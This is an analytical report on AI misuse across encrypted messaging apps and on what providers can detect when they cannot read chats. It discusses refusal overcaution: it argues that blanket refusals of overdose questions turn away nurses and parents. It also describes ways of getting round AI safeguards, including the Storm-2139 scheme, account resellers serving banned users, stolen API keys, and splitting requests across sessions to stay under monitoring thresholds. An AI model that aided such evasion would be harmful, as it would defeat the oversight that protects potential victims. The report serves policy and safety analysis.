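Telegram removed some bots, but Jarvis found replacements with consecutive numbers in their names, which suggests that the operators treated each bot as disposable. Operators could keep their customers, payment arrangements and image generator after losing a bot, and some bots may only have passed requests to a larger service. Reading more private messages would do little to stop an operator who can replace each bot Telegram removes.

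Outsiders have also studied the groups where people share such images. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* describes how AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analyzed nearly 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish Telegram groups and channels. Bots that make fake nudes were among the services members wanted most. The word "bot" appeared 16,232 times, about once in every 170 messages, although some mentions may concern harmless bots. *A Large-Scale Study of Telegram Bots*, by Cuevas, describes a collection of 492 million messages and 32,000 bots of every kind, built by following links from channels that researchers already knew. This method can reveal a lot without Telegram's help, but it will tend to miss closed groups that nobody links to.

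The images also spread outside Telegram. Jarvis recounts a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, in which AI-generated sexual images of more than 20 schoolgirls spread through WhatsApp. E2EE would have prevented WhatsApp from seeing the images, but a youth court later convicted 15 minors. In South Korea in 2024, the abuse affected more than 500 schools and universities, mostly through Telegram groups and bots, and Telegram reportedly cooperated only after public pressure. Ordinary Telegram groups do not have E2EE, so E2EE does not explain the delay.

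### Closed markets for tools and access

Some criminals sell products they made with AI, and others sell access to it. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a seller in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller advertised packages for $400 to $1,200 on dark web forums, yet seemed unable to write or repair the difficult parts without Claude. Another person used Claude to maintain an invitation-only shop for stolen payment cards, which let Anthropic see work on the shop's software without an invitation.

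Posts in a Telegram channel also helped OpenAI understand activity on its own service. OpenAI (2025) connected a group of ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminals after seeing them post evidence of their activities in the channel. The accounts had been trying to develop malware.

People who use stolen access to an AI service appear under someone else's name. A program normally identifies itself to an AI developer with an API key, a secret string that works like a password. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole such keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One operator in the same circle ran a stolen-card shop inside Telegram. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), Microsoft sued ten members of a group it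 calls Storm-2139 in January 2025, alleging a scheme to get around the protections on its Azure OpenAI service.

Resellers open many accounts and pass on requests from people whom the developer has banned or does not serve. One account that Anthropic investigated looked like a single user's but carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Another reseller used a zero data retention service to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic banned the accounts behind that reseller in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Resellers often save their customers' conversations and sell them, so access bought this way is not private.

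### AI-generated child sexual abuse material

The best figures on AI-generated CSAM come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that assesses such material and works to have it removed. *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. These counts are more useful than the IWF's figure of a rise of more than 26,000%, which is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small.

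The other 4,586 items were still images. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts them at 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity acted on that year. In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 for the six months and 4,512 for 2025, slightly below the earlier 2025 count of 4,586.

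A hotline can count only what people report or its analysts find. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) records 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. If all 8,029 items came from those reports, each contained about 16 on average, so a few large collections could change the yearly total considerably. But the number of reports also grew, so large collections are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

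Much of the material was on sites that people could open, where E2EE did not hide it. The IWF found it on both the dark web and mainstream commercial sites. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes AI companion sites that could generate criminal images alongside sexual conversations with simulated children. It says members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

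Private trading is harder to measure. Besides images, offenders exchange small files that adapt an image model to produce abuse material, including likenesses of known victims. In December 2025 IWF analysts examined one dark web forum and found 202 adapted models. People can share these files privately and use them offline, which the IWF says makes detection and enforcement exceptionally difficult. Analysts examining the forum would not see a copy that a member later sent to someone on an encrypted app.

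The 1% figure therefore cannot be used as an estimate of the share of AI-generated images in private groups. It would be too low if people who make these images at home mostly keep them or swap them in closed chats. It could be too high if commercial sites advertise AI-generated material openly while offenders exchange non-AI abuse images in private.

Report Remove lets young people in the UK report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may not have involved AI, since the total includes other kinds of editing. But a child can report an image that arrived through an encrypted app, so these reports can cover places that the IWF's analysts cannot search.

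### When private chats are the target

Some people misuse AI to spy on private conversations. Anthropic's 2026 report describes hackers who took over victims' WhatsApp accounts by linking their own devices, then exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Anthropic connects the hackers to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. Their targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. The encryption worked as designed, but WhatsApp treats a linked device as an endpoint, so the hackers received readable messages.

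Another operation, aligned with the Chinese government, collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The operator gave the text to Claude, which turned it into structured records, including profiles of Uyghurs in Syria who might be open to recruitment because of money troubles or family separation. The operator especially sought people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Claude refused several requests, including one about covert interrogation, but it translated replies in real time as the operator tried to recruit people.

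WhatsApp could not read those groups, but Anthropic could read what the operator uploaded, and it banned the accounts. This is a point in favour of letting AI developers examine misuse, because the people under surveillance had no way to detect it themselves. The case also supports E2EE, because if WhatsApp had kept readable copies of every group, a government or a hacker could have sought the same material from the company without getting into each group.

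### What encryption hid

E2EE had a different role in each case. The table shows what it hid from the messaging company and what someone else could still read.

| Case | How investigators learned of it | What E2EE hid from the platform | Who had a readable view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram romance-scam bot | A lead from an independent researcher | Nothing in the bot chat | Telegram, the bot's operator and, in part, Anthropic |
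| Cambodian task scam | ChatGPT accounts and a text sent to an investigator | The WhatsApp messages | OpenAI for the translations; probably Telegram for the later chat |
| Staged WhatsApp investment groups | Messages to an investigator and the scammers' use of ChatGPT | The group conversations | OpenAI, which had translated the script |
| Image-abuse bots | Researchers looking at public pages | Nothing on Telegram; images that users later sent through WhatsApp | Telegram and the bots' operators |
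| Fake dating apps | An investigation by Anthropic | Nothing known | The studio and, for its personas, Anthropic |
| Chinese-aligned monitoring of WhatsApp groups | The operator's use of Claude | The group conversations | The operator and Anthropic |

In the two WhatsApp scam cases, encryption prevented software from checking the chats for promises of impossible wages or demands for a deposit, which might have helped. WhatsApp still used other information, such as metadata and user reports, to ban the investment groups and, in 2026, to give OpenAI the lead that exposed the Poipet network.

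Telegram's image-abuse bots are a different kind of failure, because the company could read the chats and anyone could read the advertising. The romance-scam bot is an intermediate case. Telegram and Anthropic each had text they could read, but the most useful clue came from someone who looked at how the operator was selling the service. For these bots, acting on what was already public would probably have helped more than greater access to private content.

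### What the cases cannot measure

E2EE was decisive in few of these cases, but it may matter more often than they suggest. Investigators found each case because somebody could see some of the activity. A group that wrote its scripts with a model on its own computer, used only encrypted chats and was never reported would not appear in any company's threat report.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 criminal groups use cloud chatbots and another 1,000 run models at home. If investigators find 4% of the first kind and 0.1% of the second, they will report about 40 cloud cases and one home case. A reader who took the reports as a fair sample would think that 98% of groups used the cloud, when the true figure is half. In general,

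number of groups = number found ÷ probability of finding each one.

Threat reports give the number of misuse cases found. The probability that a case will be found is unknown, and it is likely to be lowest where encryption and local models work best for criminals.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI (2025) counted just over 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic states that its 2026 report covers the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. Both companies have reason to publish successful investigations, and Anthropic uses its own cases to argue for keeping customers' data. The cases can still be accurate, and they are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen and that certain sources of information can reveal them. However, they establish only a minimum amount of misuse and are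 a poor basis for comparing platforms. Telegram, for example, appears often partly because researchers can search so much of it.

Even when a developer finds a case of misuse, it may see only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on the service's own premises with local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the work with Claude but left the system running. If the consultant had also written the software with a local model, Anthropic would have had no account to find.

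## What changes when the AI chat itself is encrypted?

Most of the misuse described so far reached an AI developer as readable text. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced a way to chat with its AI model on WhatsApp that Meta is not meant to be able to read. This provider-unreadable AI chat runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on Meta's servers. Meta first developed the technology to let AI process messages people had sent each other under E2EE.

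### AI assistants in encrypted apps

Suppose Ana returns to a group chat, finds 200 unread messages and wants a summary. The most capable models need more computing power than a phone has, so her app would normally upload readable copies of the messages to a server. Only Ana chose to have the messages uploaded, although other people wrote nearly all of them.

Knodel and colleagues examined which uses of AI are compatible with E2EE and made four recommendations. Companies should not train shared models on encrypted messages. They should process messages on the user's own device where possible. They should process them elsewhere only if no third party can see or use the content and it is used only to answer that user's request. Companies should not describe their chats as E2EE without qualification if third parties use the content by default. Finally, AI assistants should generally be off until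 users turn them on, though this is complicated in group chats because one member's consent affects everyone.

The condition about third parties, like E2EE itself, covers anything derived from a message, even a one-word label such as "fraud". The researchers were strict partly because they expected commercial pressure to grow. Developers were running short of public training text, and private messages were an obvious next source.

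TechCentral reports that Meta may use the ordinary questions people ask Meta AI on WhatsApp to improve its models. Until recently, WhatsApp users had little choice of assistant because Meta had changed its business terms to keep other companies' general-purpose chatbots off the app. The European Commission responded with an antitrust investigation. Meta then offered its rivals access for a fee, which the Commission considered too high for them to sustain.

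On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, which has no deadline. Meta said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission has since published its full decision, and MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists the arguments the Commission rejected, including Meta's claim that technical pressures justified the exclusion.

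The order also affects who can detect misuse. The developer of a rival chatbot on WhatsApp can read and log what users send it, but Meta cannot see what users send its own assistant in the new private mode.

### One question from start to finish

Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced the private mode, Incognito Chat, for WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app, with a rollout over several months. Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a system that already produced message summaries and writing suggestions on WhatsApp. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how the system works.

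Suppose Ana asks what an abnormal liver test means. Her phone must first show that it is running the genuine WhatsApp app. It does this with an anonymous credential, a digital token that Meta can check but cannot trace to an account. Each credential works only a limited number of times, so Meta can still limit how heavily people use the system.

The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, currently Fastly. The relay sees the phone's IP address but cannot read the request. It removes the address and passes the request to Meta, which checks the credential and chooses a TEE without knowing that the request is Ana's. An insider who had broken into one TEE therefore could not steer her conversation to it.

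Before sending the question, the phone checks the TEE by remote attestation. When the TEE starts, its AMD processor computes a hash of the software it is loading. When the phone connects, it sends a random number, and the TEE creates a new key pair. The processor then signs a report containing the software's hash, the phone's random number and the TEE's new public key. AMD certifies the signing key, which is derived from a secret built into the chip. WhatsApp has AMD's root key built in, so the phone can confirm that a genuine AMD chip signed the report. The random number proves that the report is new, and the phone uses the public key to connect securely to this particular TEE.

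A hash identifies a program but does not reveal whether the program leaks conversations. The phone therefore also checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has recorded the hash in a log. Meta has promised to give eligible researchers the logged programs so that they can look for leaks. If Meta wrote a special version to spy on Ana, her phone would reject it unless it was logged, and then researchers might find it. Meta keeps its models and their standing instructions private, but says they contain no executable code.

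If any check fails, the phone sends nothing. Otherwise the phone and the TEE agree on a temporary encryption key, and the phone encrypts Ana's question with it. Meta's ordinary servers may carry the question but cannot decrypt it. Inside the TEE, software decrypts the question, the model writes an answer, and the software encrypts the answer for Ana's phone.

The TEE has no database and does not write the question to storage, so if Ana asks a follow-up, her phone has to send the earlier part of the conversation again. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session (TechRepublic, *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, 2026), and by default the messages disappear from her phone too.

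Web searches are an exception, because the TEE sends them to Meta's ordinary servers as readable text. When a response requires recent information, the model writes a query of up to 100 characters, and it can make up to five searches per prompt. Meta passes the queries to a search engine without Ana's identity, but a query that contains a name can still identify someone. Ana can see the queries or turn searching off.

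This could become a bigger problem with Side Chat, a planned feature in which Meta AI will help with a user's existing WhatsApp conversations. If Side Chat searches the web the same way, a query might include something Ben told Ana in confidence. Knodel and colleagues' conditions would rule that out, even though Meta would see only a few words and not know who wrote them.

The relay also has limits. Meta acknowledges that, for some features, the phone connects directly to the TEE after Meta's software has chosen one, which may reveal the user's IP address. Meta still could not read the question, but it could see that someone at that address was using the system.

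### What users have to trust

In an E2EE chat, Ana and Ben have to trust their phones, the app and each other. In Incognito Chat, the message is also readable inside a computer that Meta owns while the model processes it. Ana therefore also has to trust AMD and Nvidia, whose chips isolate the text, and the software inside the TEE. Her anonymity depends on Meta and Fastly not combining what they know.

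The privacy lawyers Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, consider this the closest equivalent to E2EE for a service that needs a server to do the work. That seems fair, but the two can fail differently. Researchers have repeatedly found hardware weaknesses in TEEs, and Meta concedes that attackers can bypass the protections in certain circumstances. Each TEE serves many users, so a successful attacker might read several people's conversations at once, though only those the TEE is currently processing. Someone who steals Ben's phone gets only Ben's chats, but these may go back years.

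Meta hired two security companies to examine Private Processing before its launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, including eight of high severity. In one, the TEE loaded certain settings after the processor had computed the software's hash. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and the phone's checks would still have succeeded.

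Another problem was that the phone did not contribute a random number to the attestation report. An attacker who broke into a TEE once could have copied its report and keys, then used them indefinitely to make a fake server look genuine. Meta added the random number in response.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of them low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits attributed the problems to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to the idea of a TEE, but expected other companies to make similar mistakes.

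The second review, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), examined the service that summarises WhatsApp messages. According to Christakis and Swire, NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the work and confirmed from the source code that the service did not retain messages. It also warned that users would lose their anonymity if Meta colluded with the relay.

Both companies completed their reports in August 2025, more than eight months before Meta announced Incognito Chat, and tested its foundations but not the finished feature. Meta also updates the TEE's base software about once a week, so no single audit can cover what is running now. Outside researchers have to keep checking it, which requires a reliable log. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon reported that 30 of the 40 sections of the log it examined were still at their initial entry, and that the other ten had never been set up. This casts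 doubt on how well outsiders could verify Meta's promise at the time, though, as TechRepublic points out, it does not mean that Meta could read anyone's conversations.

### Similar services

Apple introduced the same basic design in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for the device. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* calls it the clearest existing parallel to Meta's system. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in isolated hardware. Google first used it for a few features on Pixel phones, so the company could still read ordinary conversations in the Gemini app.

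Confer, a chatbot created by Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, runs its models in a TEE and encrypts saved conversations with keys that the user controls. Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, also encrypts saved conversations so that Proton cannot read them. But when Lumo launched in 2025, Proton's servers had to decrypt each new prompt outside a TEE to answer it. Proton promised not to log the prompts, which made the service closer to zero data retention than to Incognito Chat.

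All four companies can use models that refuse harmful requests, and could run a classifier while the text is readable. Proton could also start keeping suspicious prompts by changing its policy and its server software. To do the same, Apple, Google and Confer would have to change the software inside the TEE, and researchers who examine that software could notice.

### Can a company moderate what it cannot read?

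A company that cannot read a conversation cannot show it to its reviewers. Christakis and Swire argue that the company can still moderate to some extent, because the software inside the TEE has the text and can act on it.

The model can refuse if Ana asks how to build a bomb, or direct her to sources of help if she writes about suicide. A classifier can also block an answer the model generates. Meta confirms that some models in Private Processing may classify what users write, and says it has hidden the results from itself. It also conceals how much data passes to a classifier, because the amount could reveal the classifier's result.

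It is less clear which classifiers Incognito Chat uses. Christakis and Swire name three tools, including Llama Guard 2, but they rely on a Meta page about Llama 3, and Incognito Chat ran on a different model, Muse Spark, at launch. One of the three, CyberSecEval 2, is a set of tests for models and does not filter live conversations.

Christakis and Swire also describe temporary blocks for users who repeatedly try to get around the safeguards. This could work within one session because the phone sends the earlier conversation with each new prompt, so the software can count the attempts. But the TEE keeps no data after the session ends, so a longer block would have to rely on the app or the anonymous credentials. Meta's white paper does not describe such a block. The limit on how often a phone can use each credential may at least slow down someone trying hundreds of variations of a forbidden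 prompt.

Meta has compensated partly by making the assistant more cautious. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told the BBC in a report republished by MyJoyOnline that the assistant would refuse requests that could be interpreted as harmful or illegal. Incognito Chat also began as text-only, so users could not upload someone's photograph and ask for a fake nude.

This caution hurts honest users. Suppose that one in 1,000 questions about drug overdoses comes from someone planning to poison another person. If the model refuses them all, it turns away 999 other people, including nurses and worried parents. A developer with access to the conversations could answer most of these questions and investigate the few accounts whose later behaviour looked dangerous, but in Incognito Chat the model has to decide immediately whether to answer.

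Users can still report an answer, which sends that part of the conversation to Meta. This should help Meta find wrong or offensive answers, but it will rarely expose deliberate misuse. Ben can report a message that a fraudster sends him on WhatsApp, but if the fraudster asked an AI model to write it, only the fraudster can report that conversation.

### What Meta can no longer find out

In the Cambodian task scam, OpenAI's investigators could read the operators' translations as a set. If the operators had used Incognito Chat, Meta could not have read the translations and would have had only WhatsApp's metadata and any reports from the targets.

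Incognito Chat would be inconvenient for a large scam centre, because it doesn't keep conversations after they end and Meta can limit how often people use it. But the Cambodian operators were already pasting messages into a chatbot by hand, and a small group could do the same with Incognito Chat.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, 30 linked requests raised the probability of misuse from 1 in 100,000 to 66%. Software inside a TEE could in principle reach the same result if all 30 requests came in one session. If the person closed the app after every three requests, each session would start again from 1 in 100,000 and end at about 3.4 in 100,000, which is too low to flag any of the ten sessions as suspicious.

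Even if Meta found a suspicious session, it would not know which account to close. It has given up access to both the text of a conversation and the link to its user, and losing either one alone would make an investigation difficult.

A company can use a TEE without giving up this much. For the most serious cases, Meta could program the TEE to send an alert containing only an account identifier and a category such as "biological weapons". Researchers could inspect the TEE's software to check that it reported nothing else. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already separates a short alert from the underlying conversation in a similar way.

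Such a system would let Meta act against some dangerous users without reading everyone's chats. However, Meta could no longer promise that it learns nothing about a conversation. Some alerts would be false, and Meta would have no text it could use to clear the people flagged. Governments might also demand alerts for other subjects. If the TEE were processing messages between people, even a correct alert would break the condition that no third party should learn anything derived from those messages. Meta's choice is defensible if it wants to offer something close to E2EE, but TEEs would also allow other choices about what the software may reveal.

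Meta also loses information about its model. According to Social Media Today, the company cannot read incognito conversations even to check the accuracy of the answers. If the model gave thousands of people the same bad medical advice, Meta might not find out until some of them complained. Christakis and Swire expect Meta to improve the model using public and licensed text, artificial conversations and answers users report.

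Meta can also test the model and still read ordinary Meta AI chats, where new tricks for getting around the safeguards will probably appear too. But people who know they are misusing the model have a reason to choose Incognito Chat, so the chats Meta can read will tend to underrepresent them.

### When no record survives

Families have sued AI companies over deaths that they blame on conversations with chatbots. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, told the BBC that Incognito Chat could make it hard to hold Meta accountable for its model's responses. If someone dies after using it, there may be no way to find out whether the model encouraged them to harm themselves, dissuaded them for a while or had nothing to do with the death. The missing record could also hurt Meta, which would be unable to show that its model had responded responsibly.

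When two people have an E2EE conversation, at least one of their phones usually keeps a copy, whereas an incognito conversation normally disappears from the only phone that had it. WhatsApp lets people export a report of what they have sent to Private Processing, but only if they have turned this on. The report leaves out messages that are no longer available, so it may contain little of an incognito chat that has ended.

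Christakis and Swire also note that ordinary WhatsApp messages are written by people to each other, while Meta's own model writes the replies in an incognito chat. Meta is therefore producing text that it cannot inspect, which they say may weaken legal claims that depend on what a company knew.

One argument for confidentiality is that people ask AI about private matters. Cathcart said WhatsApp users wanted answers about their health, relationships and finances but felt uncomfortable giving such information to a company. A stored conversation about an illness or a violent partner can leak or end up in court, even if the company kept it only to look for misuse. Woodward has concerns about accountability, but he also thinks what people ask an AI should stay private.

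Christakis and Swire question the assumption that a provider should normally have access to every prompt. They argue that anyone demanding access has to justify the loss of privacy for the great majority of users, whose conversations are of no interest to investigators. The argument is strongest for people seeking personal advice, because they give up a lot of privacy and a reviewer would seldom find any misuse. It is weaker for campaigns like the Cambodian scam, in which requests look suspicious only when someone reads them together.

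WhatsApp could preserve some of the lost evidence without giving Meta access to the chats. It could let users save incognito chats on their phones, as it does with ordinary messages, or store them encrypted with a key that only the user has, as Confer does. A user who had received dangerous advice could then prove it, and a family might be able to recover the conversation from the phone. Deletion does protect people whose partners or parents search their phones, which is a good reason to offer it as an option.

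## What can metadata and user reports reveal?

In an ordinary WhatsApp chat, Meta gives up access to the text, but it still knows which account is sending messages, how often and from what IP address, and anyone who receives a message can show it to the company. With Incognito Chat, Meta also gives up the ability to link a conversation to the user's account.

### Catching accounts by their behaviour

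WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019), an old but unusually specific source, describes how the company's software checks an account when someone registers it, while it is sending messages, and when other users block or report it.

To register, a user needs a phone number that can receive a code. SIM cards are hard to buy by the thousand, so people who need that many accounts tend to leave a pattern. The software checks for phone numbers similar to one that was recently abused, and for computer networks that suspicious accounts have used before. In the three months before the paper appeared, about 20% of bans came at registration, before the account could send anything.

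After that, speed is the most obvious sign. WhatsApp automatically bans a five-minute-old account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, or an account that quickly creates dozens of groups. Messages that arrive without any typing are a subtler sign. The app tells Ben when Ana is typing, but a program that sends messages automatically may fail to imitate this. A new account that writes to dozens of people who haven't saved its number is harder to judge, because it could belong to a spammer or to someone telling friends about a new number. WhatsApp then considers other evidence, such as how suspicious the registration looked.

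WhatsApp can also see profile pictures without decrypting any messages. This matters in India, where fraudsters pose as police or court officials and extort money from people they claim to be arresting. The Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp Has Banned 9,400 Accounts In 2026 Linked to Digital Arrest Scams* describes accounts that used display names such as "Delhi Police" and had official-looking logos as profile pictures. WhatsApp banned the 9,400 accounts over 12 weeks.

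These methods still work fairly well when fraudsters use AI. A language model can reword a message for each target, which helps the message get past filters that look for copies of the same text, but the account still has to contact just as many strangers. AI may be more helpful to fraudsters who work slowly, because it lets them keep up long conversations that look normal to anyone who can't read them.

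In early 2019 WhatsApp was banning about two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, more than 75% of them without a recent user report. Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* now puts the total at "tens of millions of accounts per month". In the first half of 2025 WhatsApp banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres, or about 1.1 million a month, so these were probably a small share of all bans. Meta says it took down accounts before the scam centres could use them.

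For comparison, ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026) reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam-centre accounts from Facebook and Instagram in all of 2025. Encryption evidently did not prevent WhatsApp from finding similar numbers of such accounts. The figures are much weaker evidence of how much fraud WhatsApp stopped. Bans rise when detection improves, but also when scammers replace lost accounts faster, and nobody outside Meta knows how many accounts it missed. In 2019, WhatsApp described mistaken bans as rare but gave no figure.

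WhatsApp also limits how far messages spread by labelling forwarded messages and restricting how many a user can send at once. Suppose everyone who receives a rumour forwards it to as many new people as the app allows. The fifth round of forwarding would reach 3.2 million people with a limit of 20, but only 3,125 with a limit of five. WhatsApp can enforce the limit without reading the message. The limit does little against a fraudster who has a model write a new message to each target, since none of those messages is a forward. Some attackers also install modified versions of the app to escape its built-in limits, although the checks on WhatsApp's servers still apply.

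### Getting people to report

When a WhatsApp user receives a first message from an unknown number, the app immediately offers to block or report the sender. If the user reports the sender, WhatsApp receives text that it could not otherwise read. When Meta made E2EE the default on Messenger, it told users in *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) that nobody, including Meta, could see their messages "unless you choose to report a message to us".

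A group that wants to silence someone might organise a wave of false reports, so WhatsApp doesn't ban every account that exceeds a certain number of reports. It gives more weight to a report about the first message from a stranger. If the reported person did not start the conversation, WhatsApp checks whether the people reporting them coordinated.

User reports work poorly against fraud because the victim has to recognise it first. Someone who believes a scammer is their partner has no reason to report them, and by the time they find out, the money may be gone. Meta has therefore added prompts that appear earlier. When a stranger adds a user to a WhatsApp group, the app can show the user a safety overview and let them leave without opening the chat. On Messenger, according to ThaiCERT, if a conversation with a new contact resembles a scam, the app can offer to have AI examine the recent messages,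 which the user can choose to share. This is a sensible way to help someone who is unsure, though the user also shares what the other person wrote.

### How Ben can prove what he received

Moderators on an encrypted service can't look up a reported message as they could on an unencrypted one, so a user could invent a message to get someone else banned. Message franking solves this problem by letting moderators verify that the accused person sent the message. Facebook's white paper *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016, revised 2017) explains how the company built franking into Messenger's optional encrypted chats.

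It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a message and a secret key. Anyone with both can recompute the tag, but nobody can realistically produce a correct tag without the key, or find a different message that fits the same tag.

1. Ana's phone generates a random number *N* and adds it to her message to make *M*. It then computes a franking tag, *T* = HMAC(*N*, *M*). It encrypts *M*, including *N*, and sends the result to Facebook with *T* alongside.
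2. Facebook can't read *M*, and *T* tells it nothing about the text. It computes a second tag with a key *K* that only Facebook has: *R* = HMAC(*K*, *T* and the context). The context includes who sent the message, who should receive it, and when. Facebook sends both tags to Ben with the encrypted message.
3. Ben's phone decrypts the message, finds *N* and recomputes *T*. If the result doesn't match, it discards the message without showing it to him. Otherwise it saves everything.
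4. If Ben reports the message, his phone sends Facebook *M*, *N*, *R* and the context. Facebook recomputes *T* from the message, then uses *K* to check *R*.

If Ben changes a word, *T* changes and the check on *R* fails. Ana also can't make her message impossible to report by sending a bad tag, because Ben would never see the message. Facebook doesn't have to keep a copy of anything, since Ben's phone supplies the evidence. His report does not reveal the rest of the conversation, because each message has its own random number.

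With ordinary E2EE messaging, Ana can usually deny having written a message, because Ben could have forged his copy. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on moderating encrypted services, points out that franking takes away her ability to deny it to the moderator. She can still deny it to everyone else, because outsiders don't have *K* and cannot check the tag. If Ben shows a franked message to a newspaper, the newspaper still has to trust him or Facebook.

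For speed, Facebook's first version encrypted images and videos in a way that did not firmly commit the sender to one file. *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) showed that a malicious user could send an objectionable image that the recipient could see but not report. The paper also presented faster methods without this weakness.

A harder problem is that a genuine message can mislead out of context. Suppose Ana writes that she has passed her exam, then that her dog has died. Ben answers "Wonderful news!" to the first message, but his reply arrives after the second. If Ana reports only the last two messages, Ben looks cruel. Franking proves that he sent the words, and Facebook can check the time, but Ana can leave out the message he was answering.

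*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) proposes that the platform count the messages each person sends and receives. In a two-person chat, the platform keeps four counters and adds their current values to a cryptographic receipt each time someone sends or receives a message. Users can still choose which messages to report, but moderators can see when one is missing from a report. They can also see whether someone had received a particular message before replying. The method lets people report messages they sent themselves, which existing franking does not support, and it works in groups with two counters for each member. The platform learns nothing more about the text of unreported messages.

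### What providers find useful

Between April and June 2021, Riana Pfefferkorn, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, surveyed companies about methods that do not require them to read users' content at will. *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) reports answers from 13 people at 11 organisations, whose services ranged from WhatsApp, with about two billion users, to a website with 2,000. Pfefferkorn counts user reports among these methods because the company sees only what somebody chooses to show it.

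All 13 providers used user reports, while nine used metadata and nine scanned content automatically. The nine that used metadata all looked at IP addresses, account names and how often accounts took actions. They all used metadata against spam and bots, but only five used it against harassment. The table shows how many providers considered each method the most useful for a given problem. The rows do not add up to 13 because some respondents did not know or did not answer.

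| Type of abuse | Automated content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other sexual exploitation of children | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots and inauthentic behaviour | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Harassment, threats and extortion | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |

CSAM is the only problem for which scanning is clearly the most useful detection method, so adopting E2EE probably weakens a service's detection of CSAM more than its detection of other abuse. Among the nine providers that already scanned content, four found scanning the most useful method against phishing, while two chose user reports and one chose metadata. Even among these providers, user reports ranked first for harassment, because the victim knows that the messages are unwelcome, while software may mistake an argument between friends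 for abuse.

The survey measured opinions, and respondents may have understood "most useful" differently. Many respondents came through Pfefferkorn's contacts, and three of the 13 services were tiny. The survey also predates the spread of AI chatbots, and its 12 categories did not include investment fraud, romance fraud, or help with weapons. It is better evidence that companies need different methods for different problems than it is of how much misuse any method catches.

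Pfefferkorn also found that many companies made reporting harder than necessary. Of the 12 providers with a reporting tool inside the service, 11 let users report spam, but only eight let them report CSAM. She cites a survey by Thorn, an American child protection group, in which most minors felt confident about using reporting tools but fewer than half had used them for potentially harmful encounters. But more reports are not always better. When Twitter tried letting people report misinformation, it could act on only about 10% of the reports.

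In *Outside Looking In* (2022, first published in August 2021), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, assessed whether proposals for finding unwanted content were compatible with the privacy and security that E2EE is supposed to guarantee. It favoured user reports and metadata analysis as effective tools that could preserve those guarantees, but called for more work on both, including research into what encourages people to report.

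The CDT review and Pfefferkorn's survey only partly support each other, because CDT mainly judged whether a method was compatible with encryption. A compatible method can still miss most cases of a particular crime.

### When nobody will complain

A calculation with invented numbers shows why mass fraud is a good target for these methods. Suppose that each person a fraudster contacts has a 1% chance of reporting the message. The probability of at least one report after *n* people is

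1 − 0.99ⁿ.

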